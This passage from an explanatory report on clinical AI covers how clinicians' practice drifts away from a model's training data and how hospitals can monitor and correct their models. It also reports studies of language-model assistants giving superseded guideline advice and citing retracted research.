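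Nobody seems to have tested directly whether tuning raises over-reliance. Strong and colleagues report that researchers have mostly measured short-term task performance, and that 41 of the 57 studies in their review that measured trust used clinicians' self-reports. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to use a tuned or an untuned version for several weeks, then show both groups the same wrong advice.

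### Three tests a hospital can run

The quickest test is to plant wrong advice in a set of practice cases and see how often clinicians follow it. If they follow it about 60% of the time, the hospital needs roughly 92 answers to cases with wrong advice, or about three from each of 30 doctors, to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points. It needs somewhat more if some cases are much more misleading than others.

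Planting errors in real patients' records would be dangerous, so doctors have to be tested outside normal care, when they have more time and know that someone is watching. They may also become unusually suspicious if half the advice is wrong, as in the Pakistani trial. But if only 5% is wrong, the hospital needs about 1,840 answers to collect 92 given after wrong advice. The system's own past mistakes make better test cases than invented errors, because doctors will meet similar ones again. A hospital should treat the result as provisional, since written cases differ from consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language-model support for diagnosis comes from static text.

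Another test is to have doctors record their own judgment before the advice appears. This works with real patients once the right answer is known, and it separates doctors whom the advice misled from those who would have been wrong anyway. But it takes time and may change the behaviour it measures, because a doctor who has recorded an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. That could be one reason the dermatologists in the image study ignored so much good advice, although the doctors in the language-model study also answered first and changed their minds readily. To check for this effect, a hospital could ask for a first judgment in a random tenth of cases and compare the final decisions with those in the rest. If the system adapts to its users, the software must also not pass the first judgment to the model. The method doesn't suit warnings about something the doctor hasn't thought of, such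 as a drug interaction, because asking for her opinion would alert her to it.

Periods without the system can reveal a loss of skill, but only if the hospital recorded how clinicians performed before introducing the system. These periods also need to be long, because a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies from before the system and 820 from the periods without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found fewer polyps without AI, so patients may get worse care during these periods. A short interruption could make the loss of skill look larger than it is. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told the event that Tanner reports on that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". A doctor who works slowly on her first day without the system may only be out of practice with the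 older screens, so the hospital should leave the first few days out of the comparison.

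## Noticing that clinical practice has changed

When a system becomes less accurate and clinicians keep following it, more of its errors reach patients. A hospital therefore needs to notice when its clinicians no longer practise as they did in the training data. How often it should check depends on how quickly practice changes. Researchers at Stanford have measured the speed of this change using orders from their own hospital.

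### How fast learned practice ages

Chen, Goldstein and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamically Evolving Clinical Practices and Implications for Predicting Medical Decisions*, built an order recommender that learned which orders tend to occur within 24 hours of each other. They trained versions on different years of Stanford records and gave each version data from the first four hours of every 2013 admission. They then compared each version's suggestions with what clinicians ordered over the next 24 hours.

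| Training data | AUROC | Top ten suggestions that clinicians ordered | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0.888 | 3.0 | 2.4% |
| 2012 | 0.922 | 3.7 | 13.4% |
| 2009–2012 | 0.919 | 3.5 | 12.2% |
| 2013 | 0.924 | 3.8 | 16.5% |

Weighted recall is the share of clinicians' orders that appeared among ten suggestions, with rare orders counting for more. The version trained on 2009 data had only a slightly lower AUROC, but it missed nearly all of the less common orders, the ones a doctor is most likely to need help remembering. Adding three older years to the 2012 data almost tripled the number of patients but made the predictions slightly worse.

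In a follow-up, the group found that a single month of 2012 orders predicted 2013 orders better than all twelve months of 2009 (AUROC 0.91 against 0.88). Older data helped only when its weight halved about every four months:

weight = 0.5^(age in months / 4)

If an order's weight halves every four months, a year-old order counts one-eighth as much as a new one, and a three-year-old order counts 1/512 as much. If a hospital places about the same number of orders each month, its entire archive carries about as much weight as six months of new orders.

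The half-life describes how much old records should count relative to new ones. It doesn't mean that a model loses half its accuracy in four months, since the version trained on 2012 data did almost as well on 2013 patients as the one trained on 2013 data. Even the 2009 orders predicted practice better than the hospital's hand-written order sets did (AUROC 0.81). These figures come from one hospital and concern clinicians' decisions. A model of patient outcomes may lose accuracy more slowly. The sepsis model from 2008–2010 described earlier caught nearly as many cases about nine years later, although it raised more false alarms.

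Some kinds of care change much faster than others. For each common admission diagnosis, Chen, Goldstein and colleagues ranked the orders most closely associated with it in 2009 and again in 2012, then measured how far the two lists agreed:

overlap = Σ (1 − p) × p^(k−1) × Aₖ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

Aₖ is the share of the top k orders that appear in both lists, and p, set at 0.98, controls how much the top of the list counts. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

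Chemotherapy admissions scored 0.67, and eight of the top ten orders were the same in both years. Chemotherapy follows a written protocol, and the drugs that prevent its side effects had not changed much. Pneumonia scored 0.35. In 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, its leading orders included flu tests, isolation and an antiviral drug, but by 2012 ordinary antibiotics had replaced them. Joint pain scored 0.29, and only two of its top ten orders were the same, possibly because the label covers very different patients, from people awaiting planned surgery to people with an infected joint. A hospital could reasonably check a recommender for chemotherapy once a year and one for pneumonia every month.

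The clinicians changed too. About a third of those who placed orders in any year placed none the next. If all of them had been equally likely to leave, only 30% of the 2009 group would still have been ordering in 2012. The true figure is probably higher, because teaching hospitals have many trainees on short posts. Even so, a system tuned to local habits is partly tuned to the habits of clinicians who have left.

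### Changes in records, treatment and testing

Some changes affect the records without affecting care. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance claims from more than 18 million American adults around the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10, two versions of the international list of diagnosis codes. At the switch, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories rose or fell by more than 20%. At Stanford, the laboratory replaced one respiratory virus test with another. A recommender that treated the two tests as unrelated would have registered the replacement as a change in doctors' practice, although they were still testing for the same purpose.

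Faults of this kind can be easy to repair. The intensive-care model that performed worse when its hospital changed data-management systems worked with both systems after researchers modified its inputs.

New treatments are harder to spot, because a patient's findings may look the same even though her risk has fallen. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model of cardiovascular disease in England whose predictions drifted from observed rates, most likely because more people were taking statins, which lower cholesterol.

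Risks can change much faster in a new disease. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, followed 431,017 admissions at five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Mortality from sepsis associated with COVID-19 fell from 33.4% in the first quarter of the study to 14.9% in the last, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A model that had learned the early death rate would have predicted more than twice as many deaths from COVID-19 sepsis as occurred in the last quarter. Better treatment is one possible reason for the fall, but the virus and people's immunity to it also changed.

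Even medically insignificant changes in clinicians' habits can affect a model. Surgeons often draw on the skin around a mole before removing it, and the specificity of one commercial system for detecting melanoma varied by up to 40% depending on the marking. The system could therefore perform differently for a surgeon than for a family doctor. Patients' habits also change. When a celebrity publicises a diagnosis, more people without symptoms ask for the test.

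Payment rules can change who gets a diagnosis. After the new American codes mentioned earlier, recorded sepsis jumped and recorded sepsis mortality fell. We would expect this if hospitals had begun to apply the label to milder cases. A manager who saw only the death rate might think care had improved.

### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses had reported that there were too many. Dataset shift is an obvious explanation, since the model had not been trained on patients with the new disease. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' reports by counting alerts at Michigan and three other health systems, using the same alert threshold for all four.

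| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The nurses were right about the burden, because alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Cancelled operations caused part of the rise in the share of patients who triggered alerts, because they left the hospitals with fewer healthy patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to 14%, and the rest of the rise came from additional alerts.

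The study didn't measure whether those alerts were wrong. COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, and in the Massachusetts hospitals 28% of admissions with the virus met the researchers' definition of sepsis, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who really were in danger. Wong, Cao and colleagues point out that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward, and that hospitals had designed their responses for bacterial sepsis. Michigan had good reason to pause the alerts. The episode suggests that the system no longer suited the ward's work, but it is only weak evidence that the model had become less accurate.

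### When the system changes the care it learns from

A successful system also changes practice, which can make accurate predictions look wrong in the data. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of deterioration and flags them because they are above the hospital's 15% threshold. Doctors treat all of them, and treatment halves the risk. The model predicted 200 cases but only 100 occur, so it appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without accounting for treatment, the model will give similar patients a 10% risk, which is below the threshold for flagging them.

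| Version of the model | Predicted risk | Flagged and treated? | Cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| Retrained on patients the original flagged | 10% | No | 200 |
| Retrained again on the untreated patients | 20% | Yes | 100 |

The second version has learned to classify the patients as safe, but they were safe only because the first version had flagged them. The second version stops flagging them, and cases double. A third version trained only on the second version's patients would restore the alerts and start the cycle again.

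Real effects are usually smaller, because doctors ignore some alerts and would have treated some patients anyway. If r is the risk without the alert, a is the share of patients who get treatment because of it, and e is the share of cases the treatment prevents, then

observed risk = r × (1 − a × e)

If the risk without treatment is 20%, half the patients are treated, and treatment halves the risk, the observed risk is 15%. The model then looks only moderately wrong, and a hospital may be more tempted to "correct" it.

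The model's ranking of patients also appears to get worse. If the example includes 9,000 patients with a 2% risk as well as the 1,000 with a 20% risk, a model that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 0.72 without treatment. If the model flags the higher-risk group and treatment halves that group's risk, the AUROC falls to 0.63, even though the model is working as the hospital intended.

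A hospital can look for this effect at the alert threshold. Patients just above the threshold are similar to those just below it, but they trigger the alert. If observed risk follows the predictions up to the 15% threshold and then drops below them, the alerts are probably preventing cases. A change in the patients or the records would normally affect both sides of the threshold. The comparison needs many patients near the threshold. It is less reliable for sepsis because, as explained earlier, alerts can add to the recorded cases even while they prevent real ones.

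Systems that suggest orders affect later data more directly. In the randomised trial *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, some hospitals gave doctors education, feedback and prompts recommending standard antibiotics for patients at low risk of resistant infection. Doctors there used 28.4% fewer days of broader antibiotics than doctors at hospitals with routine arrangements, and neither length of stay nor time to intensive care differed significantly. An order recommender trained on records from the hospitals with prompts would learn to suggest fewer broad antibiotics, which is good while the advice is right. But if resistance later became more common, the hospital's old advice would look like its doctors' independent judgment in those records.

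### Signals to monitor

Many changes have a known date. The laboratory knows when a new troponin test starts, and the coding department knows when codes change. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that a hospital set up a committee to oversee its models, that the IT department warn the committee about changes to any system that supplies the models with data, and that frontline staff have a way to report odd model behaviour. A calendar of planned changes takes little effort to keep and can prompt a check before a patient gets a wrong score.

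For changes that nobody announces, a hospital has five kinds of signal. The delays below are rough and assume a busy hospital.

| Signal | Delay before a problem shows | Common false alarms | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as missing values or the share of patients tested | Hours to days | Seasons, renamed tests | A treatment that lowers risk without changing the findings |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | Days to weeks | Sicker patients, emptier wards | Scores that rise for some patients and fall for others |
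| Override rate | Weeks to months | New staff, busy shifts, a redesigned alert | Wrong advice that clinicians accept |
| Calibration | Weeks to months, plus the wait for outcomes | Effective treatment, new codes | Errors in opposite directions that cancel out |
| Patients' outcomes | Months to years | Any other change in care | Small or rare harms |

**Inputs** give the earliest warning and probably the most false alarms. If software checks 100 inputs every week and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, staff will get about one false alarm a week. At 1 in 10,000, they would get about one every two years, and a change as large as lactate testing becoming routine would still set off the alarm on the first day. In October 2026, researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute published AEGIS, a framework that includes a separate alarm for a model already in use. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη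 στα νοσοκομεία*, a Greek news report on it, explains that a change in the data means someone should review the system's performance, not necessarily that the system is making mistakes.

**Outputs** need more thought than they seem to, because one measure can reveal a change weeks before another. In the COVID-19 figures, the share of patients with a sepsis alert averaged 9.0% across the 24 hospitals in the eight weeks before the first case. A standard rule is to investigate when a weekly figure is more than three standard deviations from its average, which here means a share above about 10.3% or more than about 1,050 alerts a day. The share would have crossed its limit in the second week after the first case, but the number of alerts not until the fourth, about when Michigan paused its system.

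The earlier warning came from emptier wards, since the hospitals had slightly fewer alerts that week than before the pandemic. A hospital that monitored only the share would have found out sooner that something had changed, but might have blamed the model. It should track both figures. (Eight weeks is a short period from which to set a limit, and a single hospital's figures would vary more.)

**Override rates** are easy to collect, and the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists them among the things to track after launch. They work best when clinicians can tell that the advice has become worse. In the earlier example of reliance, overall acceptance fell only from 77% to 74% when the system's errors doubled. A hospital would need about 3,200 recommendations from before the change and 3,200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small. At 200 recommendations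 a week, each set would take 16 weeks to collect. Asking clinicians is often faster, as it was at Michigan.

**Calibration** tests the predictions themselves, but only after the outcomes are known. If a model predicts 50 cases a month and the true number falls to half that, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting the change after about two weeks of complete data. If cases run 20% above the prediction, the same chance of detection takes about four months of data. For a model that predicts 30-day readmission, the hospital has to wait another month for the outcomes. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital will get about one false alarm every 20 months with one model and about seven a year with 12 models.

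Staff should also check calibration separately for important groups of patients. If a model predicts 25 cases each among medical and surgical patients, and 35 medical and 15 surgical cases occur, the predicted total is correct even though the prediction for each group is off by 10.

Outcomes matter most to patients, but changes in them take a long time to detect. In the Massachusetts study, each hospital averaged about 185 admissions with presumed bacterial sepsis a month. Detecting a rise in mortality from 14.5% to 16%, again with an 80% chance, would take about 9,000 such patients before the rise and 9,000 after it. An average hospital would need about four years of data for each period, and the five hospitals together would need about ten months for each. Even then, the rise might have nothing to do with the model. Staff can learn more quickly by reviewing individual cases in which the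 system missed a patient who became seriously ill.

The signals are more useful together. If the share of patients with a lactate order and the share flagged both jump, staff should look for a new order set before they suspect a new disease. If inputs and outputs are steady but calibration worsens, the more likely cause is a new treatment or a new way of recording the outcome. Staff need to find the cause before choosing a correction, because retraining on data from a broken feed would build the fault into the model.

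### Evidence on monitoring and how many hospitals do it

The arithmetic above shows what a hospital could detect under simple assumptions, but evidence from hospitals that have tried monitoring is limited. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, describe the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous. A later review of reviews, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, concludes that researchers should move from arguing that monitoring is desirable to finding out how to do it. They still need to establish which measures should trigger action, and how to check calibration when outcomes arrive late or are rare. A hospital should therefore be wary of a vendor who promises to detect drift but can't say how many real problems the product has found and how many false alarms it has raised.

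Claims about how many hospitals monitor their AI systems are often opinions. Gena Lawday, chief quality officer at UVA Community Health in Virginia, thinks most organisations may have no one clearly responsible for monitoring, according to *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns* in Becker's Hospital Review. The same article cites a survey in which 88% of hospital executives planned to spend more on AI and analytics for decision support in 2026. A useful count would separate hospitals that checked a model once after launch from those that check it regularly and have someone who can switch it off.

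In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026), a doctor who writes about medical AI, cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. He says that nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee a system after launch. He doesn't name the review, so readers can't easily check its selection criteria or its definition of "formal".

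Even if the figure is correct, it doesn't support his conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". A paper about building and launching a system may not describe what the hospital did later. Twelve studies are also too few to rule out exceptions. If they were a random sample of projects, finding no formal oversight in any of them would still be compatible with about a quarter of all projects having it.

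A hospital can make a named person responsible for monitoring. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends this for imaging systems in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. It also recommends regular reports to the clinical director and a check that suppliers are meeting their own duties. The named person also needs the authority to act at short notice. Wong, Cao and colleagues consider any health system that uses AI in care responsible for being able to assess and disable alerts quickly. Michigan's nurses would have gained little from reporting the problem if nobody had been able to pause the alerts.

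## Correcting the system after new evidence

Monitoring can show that a system no longer fits current practice, but the hospital still has to correct it. Recalibration lag is the time between a change in evidence or practice and that correction, and it usually begins long before anyone at the hospital could have noticed a problem.

### From a trial result to a corrected model

Suppose a trial finds that a new antibiotic cures more patients with pneumonia than the one a hospital uses. A guideline committee has to weigh the trial against earlier ones and publish a recommendation. The hospital then has to adopt it, which may mean stocking the drug and rewriting an order set, and doctors have to change what they prescribe. Records of the new treatment build up only after doctors make this change, and staff need those records to retrain a model.

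*Context factors in clinical decision-making* (Schuler, Jung and colleagues, 2025) notes that new guidelines often take several years to reach routine practice. Collecting data and retraining the system add to that delay.

An order recommender that learns from doctors can't shorten the earlier stages. On the day the guideline appears, the recommender's training data include few or no patients who received the new drug, so it has little or no basis for suggesting it. A model trained on outcomes could in principle do better, by detecting that the first patients to get the drug recovered more often. But doctors choose those patients, who may have been healthier to begin with. Hospitals need randomised trials because records can mislead in this way.

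### How long old practice stays in the data

Suppose the recommender has 24 months of data, the hospital treats the same number of patients each month, and every doctor switches to the new antibiotic overnight. If all months count equally, the new drug's share of the data after m months is

m / (24 + m)

If a record's weight halves every four months, as worked best for Stanford's orders, the share is

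(1 − 0.5^(m/4)) / (1 − 0.5^((24 + m)/4))

| Months since the switch | New practice, all months equal | New practice, weights halving every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% |
| 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 6 | 20% | 65% |
| 12 | 33% | 88% |
| 24 | 50% | 98% |

A recommender that puts the most common treatment first would therefore keep ranking the old antibiotic first for two years with equal weights, but for only about four months with the shorter memory. The delay grows over time if the training window adds new records without dropping old ones, as in NYU's alert system. With five years of old data, equal weighting would keep the old antibiotic first for five years.

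Doctors rarely all switch at once. If the share using the new drug rises steadily from none to all over a year, half of them have switched after six months, but the new drug makes up only 5% of the equally weighted data and 19% of the data with halving weights. The recommender wouldn't put the new drug first until three years after the first doctors switched, or about 11 months with halving weights. Meanwhile, a doctor who is unsure whether to switch would keep seeing the old drug at the top of the list. If that persuades her to keep ordering it, her orders delay the correction further.

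Discounting old cases quickly makes the model's estimates noisier, because it is effectively learning from fewer cases. If each case's weight halves every four months, an estimate made after 30 months is about as noisy as one from 11 months of equally weighted data. For a condition that the hospital sees twice a month, that is like having 23 cases instead of 60. If 20% of those patients have a complication, the margin of error on that figure grows from about 10 percentage points to about 16.

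The hospital could discount old records at different rates for different diseases, halving their weight sooner for pneumonia than for a rare disease whose treatment hasn't changed. It could also mark the date of a known change and give less weight only to the older records that the change affects. *Consideration for Assessing Data/Models/Tools Expiration Supporting Drug Development and Clinical Decision Making* (Barrett and Turner, 2025) argues that data can expire for one purpose without anyone deleting them. For example, records of how a disease progressed before a treatment existed are still useful, but researchers should treat them with caution once patients can get the treatment.

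### A kidney equation, from publication to use

The switch to a new equation for kidney function in the United States shows how long correction can take even when nobody has to wait for new data. Doctors use an estimate called the eGFR to judge how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories usually calculate it from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Two widely used older equations, one from 2009, also included race and gave Black patients a higher estimate for the same creatinine level. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that this risked overestimating some Black patients' kidney function, which could delay diagnosis, treatment and referral for a transplant.

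Two kidney organisations formed a task force in July 2020, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. An equation without race followed in September 2021, and the task force recommended that all US laboratories use it immediately. The College of American Pathologists' *CAP Recommendations to Aid in Adoption of New eGFR Equation* (2022) urged laboratories to switch "as quickly as feasible".

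Most of the adoption dates below come from *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a paper that opposes the change. The awareness figure comes from the American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*, and the 2023 figure comes from *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*.

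| Date | Adoption of the new equation |
|---|---|
| February 2022 | The laboratory company Labcorp switches |
| March 2022 | 77% of surveyed laboratories know of the equation and 30% use it |
| April 2022 | The Veterans Administration requires it |
| July 2022 | Quest Diagnostics switches, and the US transplant network requires it |
| October 2022 | 70% of recent laboratory reports in Epic's national database use it |
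| 2023 | 66% of surveyed laboratories use it |

The last two rows count different things. Labcorp and Quest together handle over 40% of US test volume, so their decisions affected far more patients than a count of laboratories suggests. Jonathan Genzen, who chairs the College of American Pathologists' clinical chemistry committee, said in a news item from the College that early adoption was much faster than for many previous eGFR equations. Yet about a third of surveyed laboratories still hadn't switched in 2023, although they needed only to change a formula.

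The switch also changed the eGFR values that other software received for the same blood sample. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) applied the 2009 equation and the new one to creatinine results from 1.5 million adults in the US military's health system. Healio's *Race-free eGFR equations may reclassify Black adults into more advanced CKD stages* (2024) reports that 46% of Black adults with moderate to severe kidney disease moved to a more advanced stage, while 44% of a comparison group of other patients moved to a less severe one. In a risk model that uses eGFR as an input, the scores for many of these people would have changed on the day the laboratory switched.

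Some researchers dispute that the new equation is a correction. *Retaining Race* argues that the push for immediate adoption left no time for debate. It also argues that the same race-free estimate corresponds to different measured kidney function in Black patients than in others, a difference that barely existed with the 2009 equation. The College of American Pathologists' news item reports that, with all the equations, 85% of estimates for both groups were within 30% of measured function. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. A hospital that changes a formula should therefore record its reasons and keep the old version, in case later evidence favors going back.

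### Choosing a remedy

Hospitals have five main ways to correct a system, and only some of them work before records of the new practice exist.

| Remedy | Can it act before new data exist? | What it corrects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule placed over the model | Yes | Advice for the patients the rule names | Staff must maintain it and eventually remove it |
| Labels rewritten to the new guideline | Yes, if old records contain the findings the guideline uses | What the model learns to recommend | Can't supply outcomes for a treatment nobody received |
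| Withdrawal | Yes | Stops the outdated advice | Clinicians lose the system's sound advice too |
| Recalibration | No | The size of predicted risks | Leaves the ranking of patients unchanged |
| Retraining on recent data | No | Both ranking and predicted risks | Few cases at first |

Adding a rule is usually the fastest remedy that keeps the system useful. If a new guideline recommends a particular antibiotic for pneumonia, the software can list that drug first for every suitable patient, whatever the model suggests. The rule may also speed up the later stages, because doctors who follow it create records the model can learn from. But when the evidence changes again, a forgotten rule may override a model that has since become right, so each rule needs an owner and a review date.

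Rewriting labels suits changes in definitions. Oliver and colleagues could recalculate eGFR without new blood tests because the old records already contained the creatinine results. A hospital could do the same with its training data, but this may not be enough. Suppose the model predicts whether a doctor will refer a patient to a kidney specialist. Doctors saw higher estimates for Black patients and so may have referred them later. If the hospital recalculates the eGFR but keeps the old referrals as labels, the model will learn that Black patients are less likely to be referred at a given eGFR and will reproduce the delay. To prevent this, staff also have to replace the old referral labels with ones that record whether each patient should be referred under the current guideline.

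Relabelling cannot show how the hospital's own patients would have fared on a new antibiotic that none of them took. For risk scores, staff could use the trial's result instead. If the drug halved deaths in the trial, they could halve the predicted risk of death for patients who receive it. This is in effect another hand-written rule, and it assumes that local patients benefit as much as those in the trial. Staff can check that assumption through ordinary recalibration once they have enough outcomes.

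Withdrawing the old advice is the right choice when it could do serious harm and nobody can write a safe rule quickly. A hospital could turn off only the affected suggestions, such as the recommender's suggestions for pneumonia, and leave the rest running.

No published study seems to have compared these remedies on the same change in clinical practice. Judging by the data each one needs, a sensible order would be to add a rule or withdraw the advice at once, rewrite the labels where the records allow it, and retrain when there are enough new cases. Before removing the rule, staff should check in a test copy that the retrained model gives the right advice without it.

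### Outdated advice from language models

A language-model assistant learns mainly from text, so it can describe a new treatment before any local doctor has used it. But that text also contains guidelines that newer ones have replaced.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected medical questions from Cochrane reviews, which combine evidence from many studies. Of 1,535 questions that Cochrane had revisited, the verdict had changed for 512. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence on whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while the 2019 version found that they may help. Eight language models, all now old, chose the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases. But with only three possible verdicts, random guessing would have picked the outdated one about a third of the time. The study shows that the models answered these questions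 poorly, but it is weak evidence that they were biased toward outdated verdicts.

Better evidence comes from *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which used 721 multiple-choice questions about changes between guideline versions. Each question offered the current recommendation, a superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% and the two wrong answers together only 3%, so when it chose a wrong treatment, it was usually one that guidelines had previously recommended.

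A model's training cut-off, the date its training text ends, is a poor guide to this risk. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines instead of dropping at the cut-off. They suggest that older guidance appears more often in the training text. Vladika and colleagues could search the training data of only one model, and they also found that the earliest reviews were mentioned most often.

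A model can also accept outdated advice along with current advice. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o endorsed 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 40% of outdated ones. The researchers created the outdated ones by altering current advice, so the test measures whether a model notices a wrong detail more than whether it remembers old guidelines. The low rejection rate still matters when a doctor asks the assistant to confirm a dose she learned years ago.

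### Giving the model the current guideline

The obvious repair is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the question. It can work very well when the right document is the only one. The World Health Organization published new hepatitis B guidelines on 29 March 2024. Within a week, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues asked GPT-4 about five invented patients whose recommended treatment differed between the old and new versions (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). One was a man with 3,000 units of virus per millilitre of blood, and the threshold for treating him had fallen from 20,000 to 2,000. Seven physicians judged that 51% of GPT-4's answers agreed with the new guidelines without the document, and 91% when the researchers attached it. The study used only five cases, but the gain is large and a hospital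 could easily copy the design.

Retrieval improves accuracy less when the software has to find the sources itself. *A multi-query, multimodal, receiver-augmented solution to extract contemporary cardiology guideline information* describes a system that searched European heart guidelines and answered 74% of 306 exam questions correctly, compared with 62% for GPT-4 alone. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of research tools. One raised its accuracy on current guidance by 5.6 percentage points, and the other lowered it by 3.2. In one failure, the tools found the right guideline but also returned web pages that conflicted with it. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* reports the same kind of error in neurology, where models merged older sources with the current guideline.

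A model given the right evidence may still apply only part of a change. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline changes. For each change, they gave the models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, and asked for the new recommendation. The table shows results for three of the models.

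| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma 27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The last column is a strict test, because an answer fails if it omits any clinically relevant detail, such as which patients the change covers. The middle column is closer to what a hospital needs to know, and there the best model was wrong about once in 12 changes. Incomplete answers are still a warning sign. Two physicians reviewed 300 answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically wrong. (The researchers used GPT-5 to build the test and grade most of the answers, but the physicians found an even larger gap between recognising a change and applying it.)

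Qwen3 4B kept superseded content in 10.7% of its answers when a guideline changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0% when the guideline added a new recommendation. An instruction to put the updated evidence first reduced the overall rate of superseded content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share of changes applied in full.

A hospital can avoid some of these errors by keeping only the current version of each guideline in the library that its assistant searches. It should also test the assistant after every important guideline revision, using a few cases where the old and new recommendations differ. If the assistant fails, the hospital can add a hand-written rule that shows the exact wording of the new recommendation beside the assistant's answer.

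### Findings that are later reversed

So far, having a language model read new trials itself instead of waiting for an updated guideline doesn't work well. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* asked models to predict a cancer guideline update before it was published. They were right 37% to 40% of the time, although the trial data were already public. The same models were good at extracting data from trials and spotting errors, so they could help a committee work faster.

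Models may also miss much of the evidence. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three recent chatbots questions from 2026 Cochrane reviews. On average, an answer cited 39% of the studies the review included.

Updating the system quickly can also do harm if the new finding is wrong. Early evidence suggested that tightly controlling blood sugar helped critically ill patients. Wu and colleagues cite a later trial, NICE-SUGAR, which found that tight control increased deaths. A hospital that had quickly built the early finding into its alerts would have spread a harmful treatment more efficiently than its doctors could have alone.

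Journals sometimes retract a study, and AI assistants often fail to detect this. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. Three tools made for researchers didn't answer all five correctly for any article. The grading was strict, giving no credit to a tool that called a retracted article "controversial", but a doctor who read that word wouldn't learn that the journal had withdrawn the article.

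An AI system can avoid citing retracted work just by failing to find it. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked AI models 93 questions, each about a retracted stem-cell article. ChatGPT-4o drew on retracted articles in 74 answers and DeepSeek in one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind each question, so DeepSeek may not have found the articles.

The training window involves the same trade-off. A model that relies more on recent data adapts faster to new treatments, whether good or bad. If doctors adopt a mistaken practice overnight, three months later it makes up 41% of the training data by weight when weights halve at regular intervals as data ages, but only 11% when all data is weighted equally. Relying more on recent data also reduces the influence of the mistaken practice sooner after doctors stop.

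How long to wait depends on the stakes as well as the evidence. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of holding up, and acting on it now would save ten patients before the guideline appears. If the finding is wrong, acting on it would harm h patients instead. The expected gain is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × h

which is positive as long as h is below 40. A hospital could reasonably act early on a cheap, low-risk change and wait for the guideline before recommending a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. The 80% is the hard part to estimate. A third of the revisited Cochrane questions changed their verdict, but that figure overstates the risk of reversal, because the most common change was from too little evidence to a clear answer.

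If a hospital acts early, it should use a remedy it can undo. Staff can delete a rule on the day a journal retracts the trial behind it. If they have retrained the model on orders that followed the trial, they will need a copy of the earlier version or a new set of records to undo that.

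## Releasing an updated version to clinicians who know the old one

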